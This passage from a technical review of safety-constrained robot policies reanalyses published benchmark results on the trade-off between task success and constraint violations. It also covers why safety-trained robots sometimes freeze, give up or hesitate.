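| VICS-S | 77.0% (4.20) | 84.0% (1.01) |
| VICS-G | 75.5% (3.39) | 85.0% (0.86) |
| RCD | 67.5% (0.93) | 81.5% (0.26) |

All four decoders in a column use the same policy, so each result is a point that policy can reach, even though the results don't come from sweeping one setting. Mixtures of decoders can reach the points on the lines between them. The task-trained policy's results have the expected shape, with success falling by 1 point over the first 3.8 units of cost reduction and by 8 points over the last 2.5.

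Safety training matters more than the decoder here. The safety-trained policy with VICS-G has higher success and lower cost than the task-trained policy with any of the four decoders. In the first column, getting cost below 1 reduces success by about 10 points, but better training avoids that loss.

The trade-off is worse on the fetching task. With the safety-trained policy, replacing VICS-G with RCD lowers constraint cost by 42 percent (from 3.01 to 1.74) and success by 34 percent (from 55.8 to 36.6 percent of episodes). This is only slightly better than refusing tasks at random, which would lower both by the same percentage on average.

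How steep the curve looks also depends on which successes count. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the fetching test with small disturbances to the robot's movements and also recorded safe success, meaning tasks completed without a violation. Compared with policy sampling, RCD lowered task success by 17.3 points but safe success by only 5.5. About two-thirds of the lost successes had involved a violation, so losing them may matter less to a household.

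### Reading ShieldVLA's navigation results

Tayal and Nambi's main results have one point per method. On Safety-CHORES navigation, they were:

| Method | Success | Cumulative cost | Success per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-only baseline | 0.45 | 13.2 | 0.03 |
| SafeVLA | 0.59 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| ShieldVLA | 0.68 | 1.44 | 0.47 |
| VisionCBF | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.20 |

VisionCBF is a camera-based safety filter that runs on top of a fixed policy. ShieldVLA dominates SafeVLA and the reward-only baseline. VisionCBF has the least constraint violation, and nothing in the table dominates it, so the frontier consists of ShieldVLA and VisionCBF.

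Moving from ShieldVLA to VisionCBF lowers average cost per episode by 0.22 and the success rate by 44 percentage points, to 24 percent. A robot could get the same cost reduction with a much smaller loss of success by running ShieldVLA in 85 percent of episodes and standing still in the rest. Its average cost would be 1.22 and its success rate 58 percent. VisionCBF is on the frontier only because the table leaves out this mixture.

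The reduction may not matter to the designer either. Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA for this task with a budget of 2.32, and SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and VisionCBF are all below it. By the CMDP standard, the best choice is then the one with the highest success, which is ShieldVLA.

On the four benchmarks other than navigation, ShieldVLA dominates VisionCBF, although its cost on the steering task is only 0.01 lower.

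### How chance blurs dominance

The 0.22 difference in cost may be due to chance. Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA with three seeds, and its navigation cost had a standard deviation of 0.23 across them, but they report no standard deviation for VisionCBF. If VisionCBF's cost varies as much, its published value comes from a single run, and the two methods have the same true cost, a gap at least this large in VisionCBF's favour would still appear about one time in five. ShieldVLA's cost also varied by more than 0.22 when the researchers changed the colours or lighting of the rooms, ranging from 0.77 to 1.17, while success stayed between 64 and 70 percent. The 44-point gap in success is far too large to be due to chance.

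Measurement error can easily make one policy appear to dominate another. If two policies are equally good and the errors in measured success and constraint violation are independent, one policy will come out ahead on both measures half the time. In a table of four equally good policies, only about two would be on the apparent frontier on average.

In practice, the errors in success and constraint violation are often correlated. A training run that happens to produce a cautious policy tends to have less of both, which moves the point along the curve and makes false dominance less common. The correlation can also make a single policy look like a trade-off, because a plot of its separate training runs will slope upwards even though they all used the same budget.

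Drawing a frontier through the luckiest run at each setting makes the trade-off look better than it is, just as picking the best of several budgets on the test tasks can inflate a success rate. Averaging over seeds, as Spoor and colleagues did, removes most of this bias but takes a lot of computation. Their experiments, including the comparison of multiplier rules, used about 57,000 hours of processor time on tasks much simpler than fetching a mug.

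### Ratios and physical robots

Before VLA policies, some robot studies described the trade-off with a single ratio. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains two policies together. The first learns only to do the task. The second takes over and steers the robot back to safety when a safety critic estimates that the probability of a future violation is above a threshold. The researchers divided the number of successes during training by the number of violations. This ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method on six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images.

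A policy with a higher ratio and more violations than another can match the other's violations by standing still in some episodes, and it will still succeed more often. ShieldVLA beats VisionCBF in this way, with 0.47 successes per unit of cost against 0.20. But the ratio doesn't show how much the robot gets done. A robot with 90 successes and 30 violations has the same ratio as one with 3 successes and 1 violation. The Recovery RL ratio also includes harm during learning, so it doesn't directly describe the final policy.

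*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, an earlier paper from the same group (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019), describes a method with a setting, $\beta$, that one could sweep. The robot simulates each candidate plan several times with a learned model of its own movements, and discards the plan if more than a share $1-\beta$ of the simulations violate a constraint. With $\beta=0.9$ and 20 simulations, three violations are enough to rule a plan out. A higher $\beta$ makes the robot safer but leaves it fewer plans to learn from. In tasks on a physical surgical robot, including knot-tying, the method succeeded in over 75 percent of attempts within the first 50 rounds of training, while the baselines succeeded in less than 5 percent. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot reached the goal without any violation. These success rates compare methods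 and do not trace a curve across values of $\beta$.

Sweeps on physical robots are very rare. SafeDojo's physical trials and the small SafeVLA-Bench trial tested policies but did not measure how success changes as the cost limit tightens. Tayal and Nambi leave physical robots to future work, as do Nguyen and colleagues. Much of the difficulty is the number of trials required. To detect a fall in success from 80 to 70 percent by the usual statistical standards (5 percent significance and 80 percent power), researchers need about 290 trials at each setting. Five settings at two minutes per trial would take about 48 hours of robot time, not counting the time to reset the objects or repeat the training with other seeds.

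## Whether constraints raise task success

Some papers report that constrained training makes a policy both safer and more successful. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA had 83.58 percent less cost and 3.85 percent more success than FLaRe, the reward-only baseline. If constraints generally had this effect, designers would face no trade-off until the cost limit became tight.

A constraint only rules policies out, so the best possible success rate with a constraint is never higher than the best possible rate without it. Any real gain in success must therefore come from training. Reward-only training may stop short of the best policy, or may maximise a reward that differs from success, and a constraint may happen to correct either problem. An apparent gain can also come from chance, the definition of success, or a weak baseline.

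### SafeVLA's gain of three points

The success rates behind SafeVLA's headline are:

| Task | Test tasks | FLaRe | SafeVLA | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 200 | 82.2% | 86.5% | +4.3 | 3.6 |
| Safety-PickUp | 171 | 91.2% | 92.8% | +1.6 | 2.9 |
| Safety-Fetch | 172 | 60.5% | 63.7% | +3.2 | 5.2 |
| Average | | 78.0% | 81.0% | +3.0 | 2.3 |

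The 3.85 percent is a relative increase, since 81 divided by 78 is 1.0385. In absolute terms, SafeVLA completes about 3 more tasks in every 100.

The standard errors in the last column follow from the number of test tasks. If two policies with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ each run $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

None of the three differences is much larger than its standard error. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7.6 points. Two equally good policies would differ by at least 3 points about one time in five.

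These figures could change slightly if both policies ran exactly the same tasks, because pairing the results would make the comparison more precise. Even with a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 between the two policies' outcomes, the average difference would be only 1.8 standard errors. The figures could also change slightly because some of the published rates do not match the stated numbers of tasks. A rate of 82.2 percent, for example, would require 164.4 successes in 200 tasks. A few episodes may be missing from some tests.

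Detecting a rise in success from 78 to 81 percent, with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, would take about 2,800 episodes per policy. The three tests together have 543. They are more informative about losses, since a drop of more than 1.5 points would be hard to reconcile with the data. Reducing safety cost by over 80 percent without a noticeable fall in success is important even if success does not rise.

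These calculations account only for chance variation across test episodes. A second training run could produce a different policy, and the main results include only one value per method and task. Zhang and colleagues also trained SafeVLA with two other rules for updating the multiplier. Average success over the three tasks was 78.5 percent with the PID rule and 81.7 percent with the augmented Lagrangian. The choice of update rule therefore changed success by as much as the effect attributed to the constraint. On the pick-up task, the PID version succeeded in 86.2 percent of episodes, 5 points below FLaRe.

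In DivScene, a set of 81 types of simulated scene that differ from the training houses, SafeVLA succeeded in 39 percent of episodes and FLaRe in 37 percent. Their average costs were 1.0 and 10.5. Most of the gain in success came from shops, where SafeVLA led by 9 percentage points. The two policies had the same success rate in workplaces, public buildings and a group of especially hazardous scenes.

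A test with reworded instructions gives stronger evidence of a gain. When the researchers replaced words in the navigation instructions with synonyms, FLaRe's success fell from 82.2 to 57.0 percent and its cost rose from 12.4 to 41.5. SafeVLA's success fell only to 74.9 percent, with a cost of 2.5. If each policy ran 200 episodes, the 18-point gap is nearly four standard errors. A robot that has trouble identifying its target may spend longer wandering or pushing against furniture, and a tendency to avoid collisions could then help it recover. The paper gives no results for FLaRe under the other disturbances, such as added image noise, so it is unclear how widely this advantage applies.

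### Whether cost and success are decoupled

Zhang and colleagues also argue that SafeVLA's safe behaviour is "largely decoupled from task success". To test this, they correlated the cumulative cost of each episode with whether it succeeded:

| Policy | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | −0.395 | 0.00000002 |
| SafeVLA | −0.179 | 0.0136 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if cost and success were unrelated. The researchers used a 1 percent significance level, so they counted FLaRe's correlation as significant and SafeVLA's as absent. At the more common 5 percent level, SafeVLA's would also be significant.

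A non-significant result does not show that there is no correlation. The published figures imply a sample of about 189 episodes, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for SafeVLA's correlation of roughly −0.31 to −0.04, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate correlation to almost none. SafeVLA's correlation appears to be weaker than FLaRe's, but the p-value for that difference is about 0.02, so it would not be significant at the 1 percent level either.

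A weaker correlation would also be expected simply because SafeVLA's costs vary less. Correlation depends on the spread of the data as well as on how much success falls with each unit of cost. In a straight-line fit,

$$\text{change in success per unit of cost}= r\,\frac{s_{\text{success}}}{s_{\text{cost}}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation and each $s$ is a standard deviation. Given the two correlations and the two success rates, success falls more steeply with cost for SafeVLA than for FLaRe if the standard deviation of SafeVLA's cost is less than about two-fifths of FLaRe's. It very probably is, because the researchers report that SafeVLA's highest cost was a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. For SafeVLA, then, each additional collision may go with a larger drop in success.

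Neither correlation shows that collisions cause failures. A failed episode can last the full 600 steps, leaving more time for collisions than a successful one, which ends earlier. A robot that cannot find the bed may collide more because it is still searching. Comparing collisions over, say, the first 100 steps of each episode would reduce the effect of episode length.

### Equal task success on SafeLIBERO

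*SafeDojo* allows a more direct comparison because it reports both task success and safe success for policies with and without a constraint. It tests them on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of four groups of four tasks in which a simulated arm must move objects on a table without touching an obstacle. At Level I the obstacle is close to the target object, and at Level II it is farther away but in the arm's path. All the policies started from the same imitation-trained version of OpenVLA-OFT and trained only on Level I.

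| Method | Safety mechanism | Level I: task success | Level I: safe success | Level II: task success | Level II: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Safe demonstrations only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS | Safety filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% |
| PPO | None beyond the demonstrations | 54.1% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| SafeVLA | Constraint | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
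| WoVR | None beyond the demonstrations | 50.6% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 44.0% |
| WMPO | None beyond the demonstrations | 60.6% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 46.1% |
| SafeDojo | Constraint | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, is SafeVLA's reward-only counterpart in this comparison. At Level I, the two have nearly the same task success (54.12 percent for PPO and 54.25 percent for SafeVLA), but SafeVLA has higher safe success (45.00 percent, against 39.88 percent for PPO). The constraint mostly replaced unsafe successes with safe ones. Every published rate for a single task is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests 50 episodes per task, or 800 per level. If so, the Level I difference in safe success is about 2 standard errors. At Level II, SafeVLA leads by 4.4 points in task success (about 1.8 standard errors) and 6.2 points in safe success (about 2.5 standard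 errors).

The physical trials show the same pattern. PPO and SafeVLA each made 50 attempts across five tasks with a Franka arm. PPO completed 18 and SafeVLA completed 20, but PPO succeeded without contact with the obstacle in only 7 attempts, compared with 18 for SafeVLA.

SafeVLA and PPO had the same average task success at Level I, but the results differed by kind of task. In the three groups of shorter tasks, SafeVLA's task success was 3.8 points higher on average. In the fourth group, where the arm has to place two objects one after the other, it was 11 points lower. SafeVLA's safe success in that group was 31.0 percent, nearly the same as PPO's 31.5 percent, so the constraint removed unsafe successes there without adding safe ones.

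Two tasks illustrate these opposite effects. When the arm had to lift a bowl off a small dish and put it on a plate, the constraint raised task success from 30 to 48 percent and safe success from 28 to 42 percent. When it had to put a can of soup and a box of cream cheese into a basket, the constraint lowered task success from 72 percent with PPO to 56 percent with SafeVLA, but raised safe success from 14 to 32 percent. Evidently PPO could touch the obstacle and still finish the second task, and SafeVLA lost some of those completions. These are two of the more extreme results among 16 tasks with 50 episodes each, so chance probably exaggerates both.

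SafeDojo has the highest average task success at both levels, but this is weak evidence that its constraint helps. WMPO and WoVR also train policies inside a learned video model, but without a constraint. At Level I, their task success differs by 10 points, while SafeDojo is 3.9 points above the better of the two. Design differences other than the constraint could easily account for SafeDojo's lead.

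An experiment on one task comes closer to isolating the effect of the constraint. SafeDojo had a task success rate of 60 percent and a safe success rate of 48 percent with constrained optimisation, compared with 40 and 34 percent with unconstrained optimisation. The paper attributes the loss to collisions that block the arm, loosen its grip or move the target object. However, WMPO and WoVR, which are also unconstrained, had task success rates of 56 and 58 percent on the same task. Most of the 20-point gap may therefore be due to the unconstrained version of SafeDojo performing poorly for an unconstrained method.

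### The cost of the AEGIS filter

AEGIS, by Songqiao Hu and colleagues, is a control-barrier safety filter. In SafeDojo's Level I tests, adding it to OpenVLA-OFT lowered task success from 52.12 to 32.38 percent and safe success from 39.0 to 28.5 percent.

The filter raised the average share of collision-free episodes across the 16 tasks from 64 to 82 percent, the highest of any method in the comparison. But many of the additional collision-free episodes were failures. In one task, the arm has to put a mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding beside it. With AEGIS, the arm avoided the obstacle in every episode but never completed the task, while the unfiltered policy succeeded in 38 percent of episodes.

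One likely reason is that the policy was trained on demonstrations in which nothing altered its actions. When a filter pushes the arm aside, the next camera image may show a position that the demonstrations rarely covered, and the policy may be unable to continue from there. The filter also cannot distinguish detours that still lead to the goal from those that don't. *SafeDojo* mentions excessive caution after filtering as one reason that baselines failed on the physical robot.

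The size of the loss in task success depends on the set-up. In the tasks with two placements, AEGIS seems to have had less time, because its failed episodes ended at 500 steps while every other method averaged more than 520 steps on at least one of those tasks. This cannot explain the loss on the shorter tasks, where average success still fell from 54.5 to 38.8 percent. On the four tasks that vary the bowl's starting position, task success fell by only 2 points and safe success rose from 22.5 to 26.5 percent. On the physical arm, the policy completed 10 of 50 attempts without AEGIS and 9 with it, and safe successes rose from 5 to 8.

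SafeDojo tested AEGIS as a baseline for its own method, on a base policy of its choice. The results show that a filter can lower task success by 20 points, but not that filters generally do.

### Training on pairs of successes

Another way to make a policy safer is to show it two successful attempts at the same task and train it to prefer the safer one. Fan and colleagues tried this on $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA policy that already succeeded in 99.5 percent of episodes on one group of LIBERO tabletop tasks. They ran it 1,600 times, labelled the successful episodes as safe or unsafe with the safety checks from their SafeVLA-Bench audit, and formed 607 pairs from episodes with the same starting conditions. They then trained the policy with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred behaviour in each pair more likely relative to the other.

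The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each policy on 200 new episodes:

| Policy | Task success | No violation | Success but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% |
| Average of three seeds | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% |
| Best seed | 100.0% | 94.5% | 5.5% |

Safe success, the first column minus the last, rose from 85.0 to 90.5 percent on average. Task success fell by 0.8 points, or fewer than two episodes in 200. Both episodes in every training pair were successful, so a safe failure was never ranked above an unsafe success. This removes one common reason for a trade-off, although the policy can still lose some skill as its weights change.

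The same table shows how selecting a training run can create an apparent gain. If only the best seed were reported, safety training would appear to have raised success to 100 percent, but the other two seeds averaged about 98 percent, below the original policy. The original policy failed only once in 200 episodes, so the measured success rate could have risen by at most 0.5 percentage points.

### A safeguard that also shapes training

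*Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter with training. The policy, also based on $\pi_{0.5}$, plans the next 20 arm positions by refining an initial guess in several steps. The filter tests points along each step with a collision checker that returns only yes or no. If a point is unsafe, the filter cuts the step short just before that point.

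The same safeguard operates during training. When it cuts a step short, further yes-or-no tests around that point estimate which way the boundary of the safe region faces. The training update uses this direction, so the policy can learn to move along the boundary instead of repeatedly running into it.

In the researchers' test, a simulated arm had to carry a bottle past another bottle without hitting it or the table. They ran each version 30 times:

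| Version | Initial guess | Successes | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Random | 13 of 30 | 78% |
| No safeguard | Near the arm's current position | 0 of 30 | 94% |
| Safeguard, without learning from the boundary | Near the arm's current position | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Full safeguard | Near the arm's current position | 11 of 30 | 100% |

Ma and colleagues describe the safeguard as preserving task performance, based on the 13 and 11 successes. With so few episodes, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 30 points to a gain of nearly 20.

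The choice of baseline matters even more. The safeguard must start from a safe point, so its initial guess is near the arm's current position. It raised successes from 0 to 11 compared with the unsafeguarded policy that starts from the same kind of guess, but lowered them from 13 to 11 compared with the better unsafeguarded policy. The second comparison is more useful to someone deciding whether to add a safeguard, because nobody would choose a policy that always fails.

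Some of the 13 successes without a safeguard probably included unsafe steps, so the safeguard may have increased the number of tasks completed safely, which the paper does not report. The safeguard relies on exact object positions from the simulator, and it increased the time to plan each set of movements from 0.07 to 1.3 seconds.

### How a constraint can help training

*SafeDojo* explains the higher task success under constraints by the fact that collisions get in the way of the task. This is plausible, but a policy trained only on task reward should also learn to avoid such collisions. A safety cost may help because it gives earlier and clearer feedback than task reward does.

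Suppose knocking the table at step 20 lowers the chance of a successful grasp at step 200 by 30 percentage points, and a successful grasp earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth $0.99^{180}$, or about 0.16, at step 20, so the knock lowers the expected return by about 0.05. This loss is hard to detect because many other things also affect the grasp. A safety cost of 1 arrives immediately after every collision. Even with a multiplier of 0.1, it gives a penalty of 0.1, which is twice the expected loss and much easier to learn from.

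The SafeVLA results suggest that constraints raise success only slightly on the pick-up task. SafeVLA's safety cost was 95 percent lower than FLaRe's, but its success rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher. FLaRe still picked up the object in 91 percent of episodes, so most of its collisions must have been harmless to the task.

Corner collisions are a better candidate explanation for the gain in success, because a stuck robot cannot reach its goal. In a breakdown of SafeVLA's results by event type, the average cost of corner collisions was 7.79 for FLaRe and 0.54 for SafeVLA. If that difference came entirely from 4.3 percent of episodes, the robot would have spent about 170 steps colliding in each of them. Freeing the robot in those episodes could account for the full 4.3-point gain on the navigation task. This is only a consistency check, since the published averages do not show which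 episodes the collisions occurred in.

A constraint can also raise success by replacing a badly chosen penalty. SafeVLA's success rate was higher than that of FLaRe-RS, the fixed-penalty baseline, by 11.5 points on navigation and 18.7 points on fetching, or about 3 and 3.5 standard errors. Developers who already use a fixed penalty may therefore improve both safety and success by switching to a budget. Because both are safety methods, this comparison doesn't show that adding safety to a reward-only policy would raise its success.

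Task success and safety also depend on the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA in simplified one-room scenes without the hazards, its success on the navigation task fell from 86.5 to 64.5 percent and its safety cost rose from 1.85 to 5.01. The constraint did not replace practice at finding objects across several rooms.

None of these mechanisms applies when the reward depends on the behaviour that the constraint limits. In Spoor and colleagues' legged-robot tasks, for example, the reward and the constraint both depend on speed, so even a perfectly trained robot has to give up some reward when the limit is binding. A constraint that stops a legged robot from damaging its joints or falling could have a different effect, because a fallen robot earns no reward.

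### Definitions and baselines that create a gain

If only violation-free successes count, a constraint can raise the success rate without increasing the number of tasks the robot completes. In the SafeLIBERO results at Level I, the constraint raised success by 5.1 points under this definition, but by only 0.1 points when all completed tasks were counted.

Tayal and Nambi count a task as successful only if it is completed without violations. By this definition, they report that ShieldVLA raises success by 13 percentage points over SafeVLA, averaged over five environments. The figure matches their table, but some of the gain could come from tasks that both policies completed, SafeVLA unsafely and ShieldVLA safely. They also report an average cost reduction of 57 percent, but their published costs give 47 percent if each environment counts equally, or 55 percent if the costs are summed first.

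A weak baseline can have a similar effect. Tayal and Nambi describe their unconstrained policy as an upper bound on task performance, yet it has the lowest success rate in four of the five environments. Part of the reason may be that unsafe completions do not count. But a change in the definition of success does not affect cost, so the costs give some indication of how the researchers trained this policy:

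| Policy | Navigation: success (cost) | Fetching: success (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Tayal and Nambi's unconstrained policy | 45% (13.2) | 15% (14.1) |
| Imitation-trained policy in the SafeVLA paper | 43% (13.5) | 14% (14.0) |
| FLaRe | 82% (12.4) | 61% (43.4) |

On fetching, the unconstrained policy has almost the same cost as the imitation-trained policy and about a third of FLaRe's, so it may have had no reinforcement learning at all. But Tayal and Nambi say that all methods had the same number of environment interactions and policy updates. The close match may also be a coincidence, because the image encoders differ, and the two imitation policies in the SafeVLA paper that share Tayal and Nambi's encoder had fetching costs of 32 and 41.

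If the unconstrained policy was trained only by imitation, comparing it with ShieldVLA mixes the effect of reinforcement learning with the effect of safety training. In the SafeVLA paper, SafeVLA's success rate on fetching was 49.7 points higher than the imitation-trained policy's. FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning without a constraint, was 46.5 points higher than the same policy, so reinforcement learning alone can account for most of the gain.

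## Hesitation, stopping and giving up

Some robots with safety training or safety filters pace back and forth, stand still, or declare a task over before finishing it. When the limit on constraint violations is tight enough, standing still can be the best policy. But robots also do these things when they could finish safely within that limit. Researchers have traced the problem to harsh penalties early in training, pessimistic predictions about moving people, safety checks that consider only the next action, and crude labels for danger.

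### Penalties early in training

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated robots that learn from scratch. In one task, a robot hand must turn a pen to a target orientation without dropping it. A drop counts as 1 towards the safety limit and can happen only once per episode, so the limit is roughly the share of episodes in which the hand may drop the pen. The researchers trained the hand with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that tries to keep the policy within the limit at every update, and repeated the training with progressively lower limits. The hand dropped the pen less often but also learned less of the task. At a limit of 0.01, about one drop per hundred episodes, it didn't move at all. Training with a limit of zero also failed, so the researchers used 0.1 for their main experiments on this task.

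They attribute the inaction to primacy bias, the tendency of a learning program's earliest experiences to have a lasting influence on it. An untrained hand often drops the pen when it moves its fingers, so many of its early attempts at moving end badly. In an invented example, moving at first earns +1 in 5 percent of episodes and −1 in 60 percent. The average reward for moving is then −0.55, compared with 0 for staying still. A robot that settles on staying still never gets the practice that would raise its success rate.

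The pen experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that almost any useful movement carries more than a 1 percent risk of a drop. A second experiment is more convincing because a safe route exists. An agent on a small grid must cross an island to a goal, and stepping into water ends the episode with a penalty. With a standard learning algorithm, the agent gave every square a low value, including the safe ones. It had no action for staying in place, so it ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to its input, the same algorithm learned to reach the goal.

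One known remedy for primacy bias is to reset the network during training so that it explores again. In the island experiment, resets led to many more falls into the water and little improvement in performance. Mani and colleagues instead train a second network to predict how many steps away the nearest unsafe state is, and give that prediction to the policy. In a driving simulator, this raised CPO's success rate from 9 to 47 percent and lowered the total cost during training from 2,715 to 1,997. With five training runs per method, the gain in success is about 2.4 standard errors. Since success and safety both improved, much of CPO's original caution probably came from a failure to learn.

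VLA policies should be less prone to this problem because they usually learn from demonstrations before safety training begins. This advantage is smaller on tasks that they learned poorly from the demonstrations. Even so, SafeVLA started from a policy that rarely completed a fetching task and learned to complete most of them.

### Crowds in which every path looks unsafe

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each person will go and rules out any path with too high a risk of collision. In a dense enough crowd, no path remains, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres where a person would walk through.

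Collision risk rises quickly with the number of people near a path. Suppose each person adds an independent 5 percent chance of collision, and the robot is allowed a total risk of up to 20 percent. With four people near the path, the risk is 18.5 percent and the robot proceeds. With five, the risk is 22.6 percent and the robot rejects the path, so it freezes if every path has five people near it.

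More accurate predictions of each person's movement would help, but Trautman and Krause argued that they would not be enough. Three people walking side by side down a corridor may leave no gap wide enough for the robot. Even if the robot knew their present courses exactly, it would find no free path, although one of them would probably step aside as it approached. The robot fails because it treats people as obstacles that move regardless of what it does. Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the paths of the robot and the people jointly, giving more weight to outcomes in which they make room for each other.

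In 2015 Trautman, Jeremy Ma and colleagues reported 488 runs of a robot through a crowded university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner, so its pessimistic predictions did not make it safer. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the robot is likely to freeze or get in people's way, and steers around that area. The researchers reported over 80 percent less freezing in difficult scenarios.

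Relying on cooperation is also risky, because a robot designed to count on people stepping aside may drive towards someone who hasn't seen it. The SafeVLA and SafeDojo experiments provide little evidence about this trade-off, since their hazards are mostly furniture and other objects that don't move out of a robot's way.

### Safe actions that lead nowhere

A robot can also get stuck after a series of harmless actions. Nguyen and colleagues call an action a safe dead end if it passes the safety check but leaves the policy no chance of completing the task safely. Another controller might still complete the task from the same position.

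They illustrate this with four possible actions:

| Action | Policy's probability | Passes the check on the next action | Chance of safe completion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | No | 0 |
| Safe dead end | 8/27 | Yes | 0 |
| Less promising route | 2/27 | Yes | 25% |
| More promising route | 1/27 | Yes | 100% |

Removing the shortcut leaves the dead end with 8/11 of the remaining probability. A robot that always takes the most likely permitted action will therefore never finish. One that chooses at random according to the remaining probabilities will finish safely about 14 percent of the time. To find the best action, the robot has to consider both whether the next move is safe and what it is likely to do afterwards.

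An episode that the researchers selected as an illustration shows the problem in a simulated house, where a trained policy must find an apple. They ran it with three of their decoders:

- With the policy's own choices, the robot kept retrying forward moves that failed, and ended without success at a cost of 23.
- With RCD, which scores the safety of each next move, the robot ended the episode near the same spot at a cost of 3.
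- With VICS-G, which steps in only after warning signs, the robot replaced some of the retries with turns and backward moves. It reached the apple at a cost of 11.

Judged by cost alone, the robot that gave up did best.

The same pattern appears across three tasks, each tested with a policy trained mainly for the task and with a safety-trained one. The table gives changes relative to the policy's own choices:

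| Task and policy | RCD: success (points) | RCD: cost | RCD: steps | VICS-G: success (points) | VICS-G: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-up, task-trained | −11.9 | −44% | −19% | 0.0 | −2% |
| Pick-up, safety-trained | −7.5 | −36% | −10% | +0.6 | −14% |
| Navigation, task-trained | −10.5 | −88% | −23% | −2.5 | −58% |
| Navigation, safety-trained | −3.5 | −77% | −10% | 0.0 | −24% |
| Fetching, task-trained | −18.0 | −80% | −28% | +2.3 | −28% |
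| Fetching, safety-trained | −20.3 | −50% | −5% | −1.2 | −13% |

RCD shortened the average episode in every setting, while VICS-G changed it by less than one step. Part of RCD's lower cost therefore comes from spending less time on the task.

RCD's scoring rule favours ending the episode after a collision, because it penalises every further movement but does not apply most of that penalty to the action that ends the episode. Suppose the robot has just hit a door, and the safety monitor records a safety cost of 1, a total cost of 1, a failed move and a collision. Together these lower the score of a turn by about 4.1. Since RCD adds this score to the logarithm of the policy's probability, the robot will end the episode unless the policy rates some turn at least 60 times as likely as ending ($e^{4.1}\approx 60$).

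VICS-G uses the same penalty but restricts when the robot can switch to ending the episode. The target must be in view and, on the pick-up and fetching tasks, no more than 1.2 metres away if the distance is known. This rule may explain much of the difference in success, but a real robot would need another way to judge visibility and distance, which VICS-G gets from the simulator. The part of VICS-G that estimates future prospects seems to matter less. Differences in cost and violations between versions with and without it could be due to chance in all six settings, and success on task-trained navigation was 3 points lower with it.

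These results don't show that every check on the next action performs poorly. Nguyen and colleagues adapted RCD from SafeDec, an earlier method that checks predicted paths, but their version scores only the current situation.

Many of the completions lost to RCD were unsafe. In a separate test on 172 fetching tasks, the robot completed 98 with the policy's own choices and 69 with RCD, but 49 completions were free of violations in both cases. In the ordinary version of the simulator, however, RCD lowered safe completions from 53 to 44.

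### Labels that trigger caution too early

ShieldVLA can become over-cautious if its labels for danger are too crude. Tayal and Nambi tested this in four environments by replacing its graded ratings with a label of +1 for a safe step and −5 for a collision:

| Environment | Graded: success (cost) | Binary: success (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot reaching a ball | 54% (6.90) | 31% (2.80) |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 45% (3.50) | 25% (1.20) |
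| Safety-CHORES navigation | 68% (1.44) | 65% (1.60) |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 49% (5.50) | 60% (7.14) |

The table shows a large loss from binary labels in only two of the four environments, although the paper reports that performance collapses in three. On navigation, the 3-point gap is no larger than the variation between training runs. On fetching, binary labels gave 11 points more success, and the cost, though higher, was still below the training budget of 8.67, so the policy with binary labels is better on that task by the CMDP standard.

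Tayal and Nambi's explanation for the losses is that binary labels carry no information about danger until a collision happens, so the gate switches to safety too early. The critic's update rule gives an idea of how early. If the policy is heading for a certain collision in $k$ steps, the critic's estimate with binary labels works out as

$$Q_k = 1-6\gamma^k$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of zero, this value is negative for the last 178 steps before the collision. Training episodes for the wheeled robot last at most 100 steps, so the policy could spend a whole episode learning only from the safety signal. If the labels were instead 0.5 for a safe step and −0.1 for a collision, the gate would switch 18 steps before the collision.

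The second pair of labels in this calculation is also binary, so the size of the collision label matters as well as the lack of intermediate values. Labels of +1 and −1 would give 69 steps of warning. The experiment changed both the scale and the detail of the labels, so it can't show which change caused the losses.

A difference in how the critic learns may explain why this problem did not appear on the Safety-CHORES tasks. In the two environments with continuous movements, the critic is trained as if the robot's next action will come from the current policy, so a clumsy policy makes even distant obstacles look dangerous. On Safety-CHORES, where the robot chooses among 20 fixed actions, the critic is trained as if the robot will take the safest one. A robot far from a door can always turn away, so the critic should rarely flag its position.

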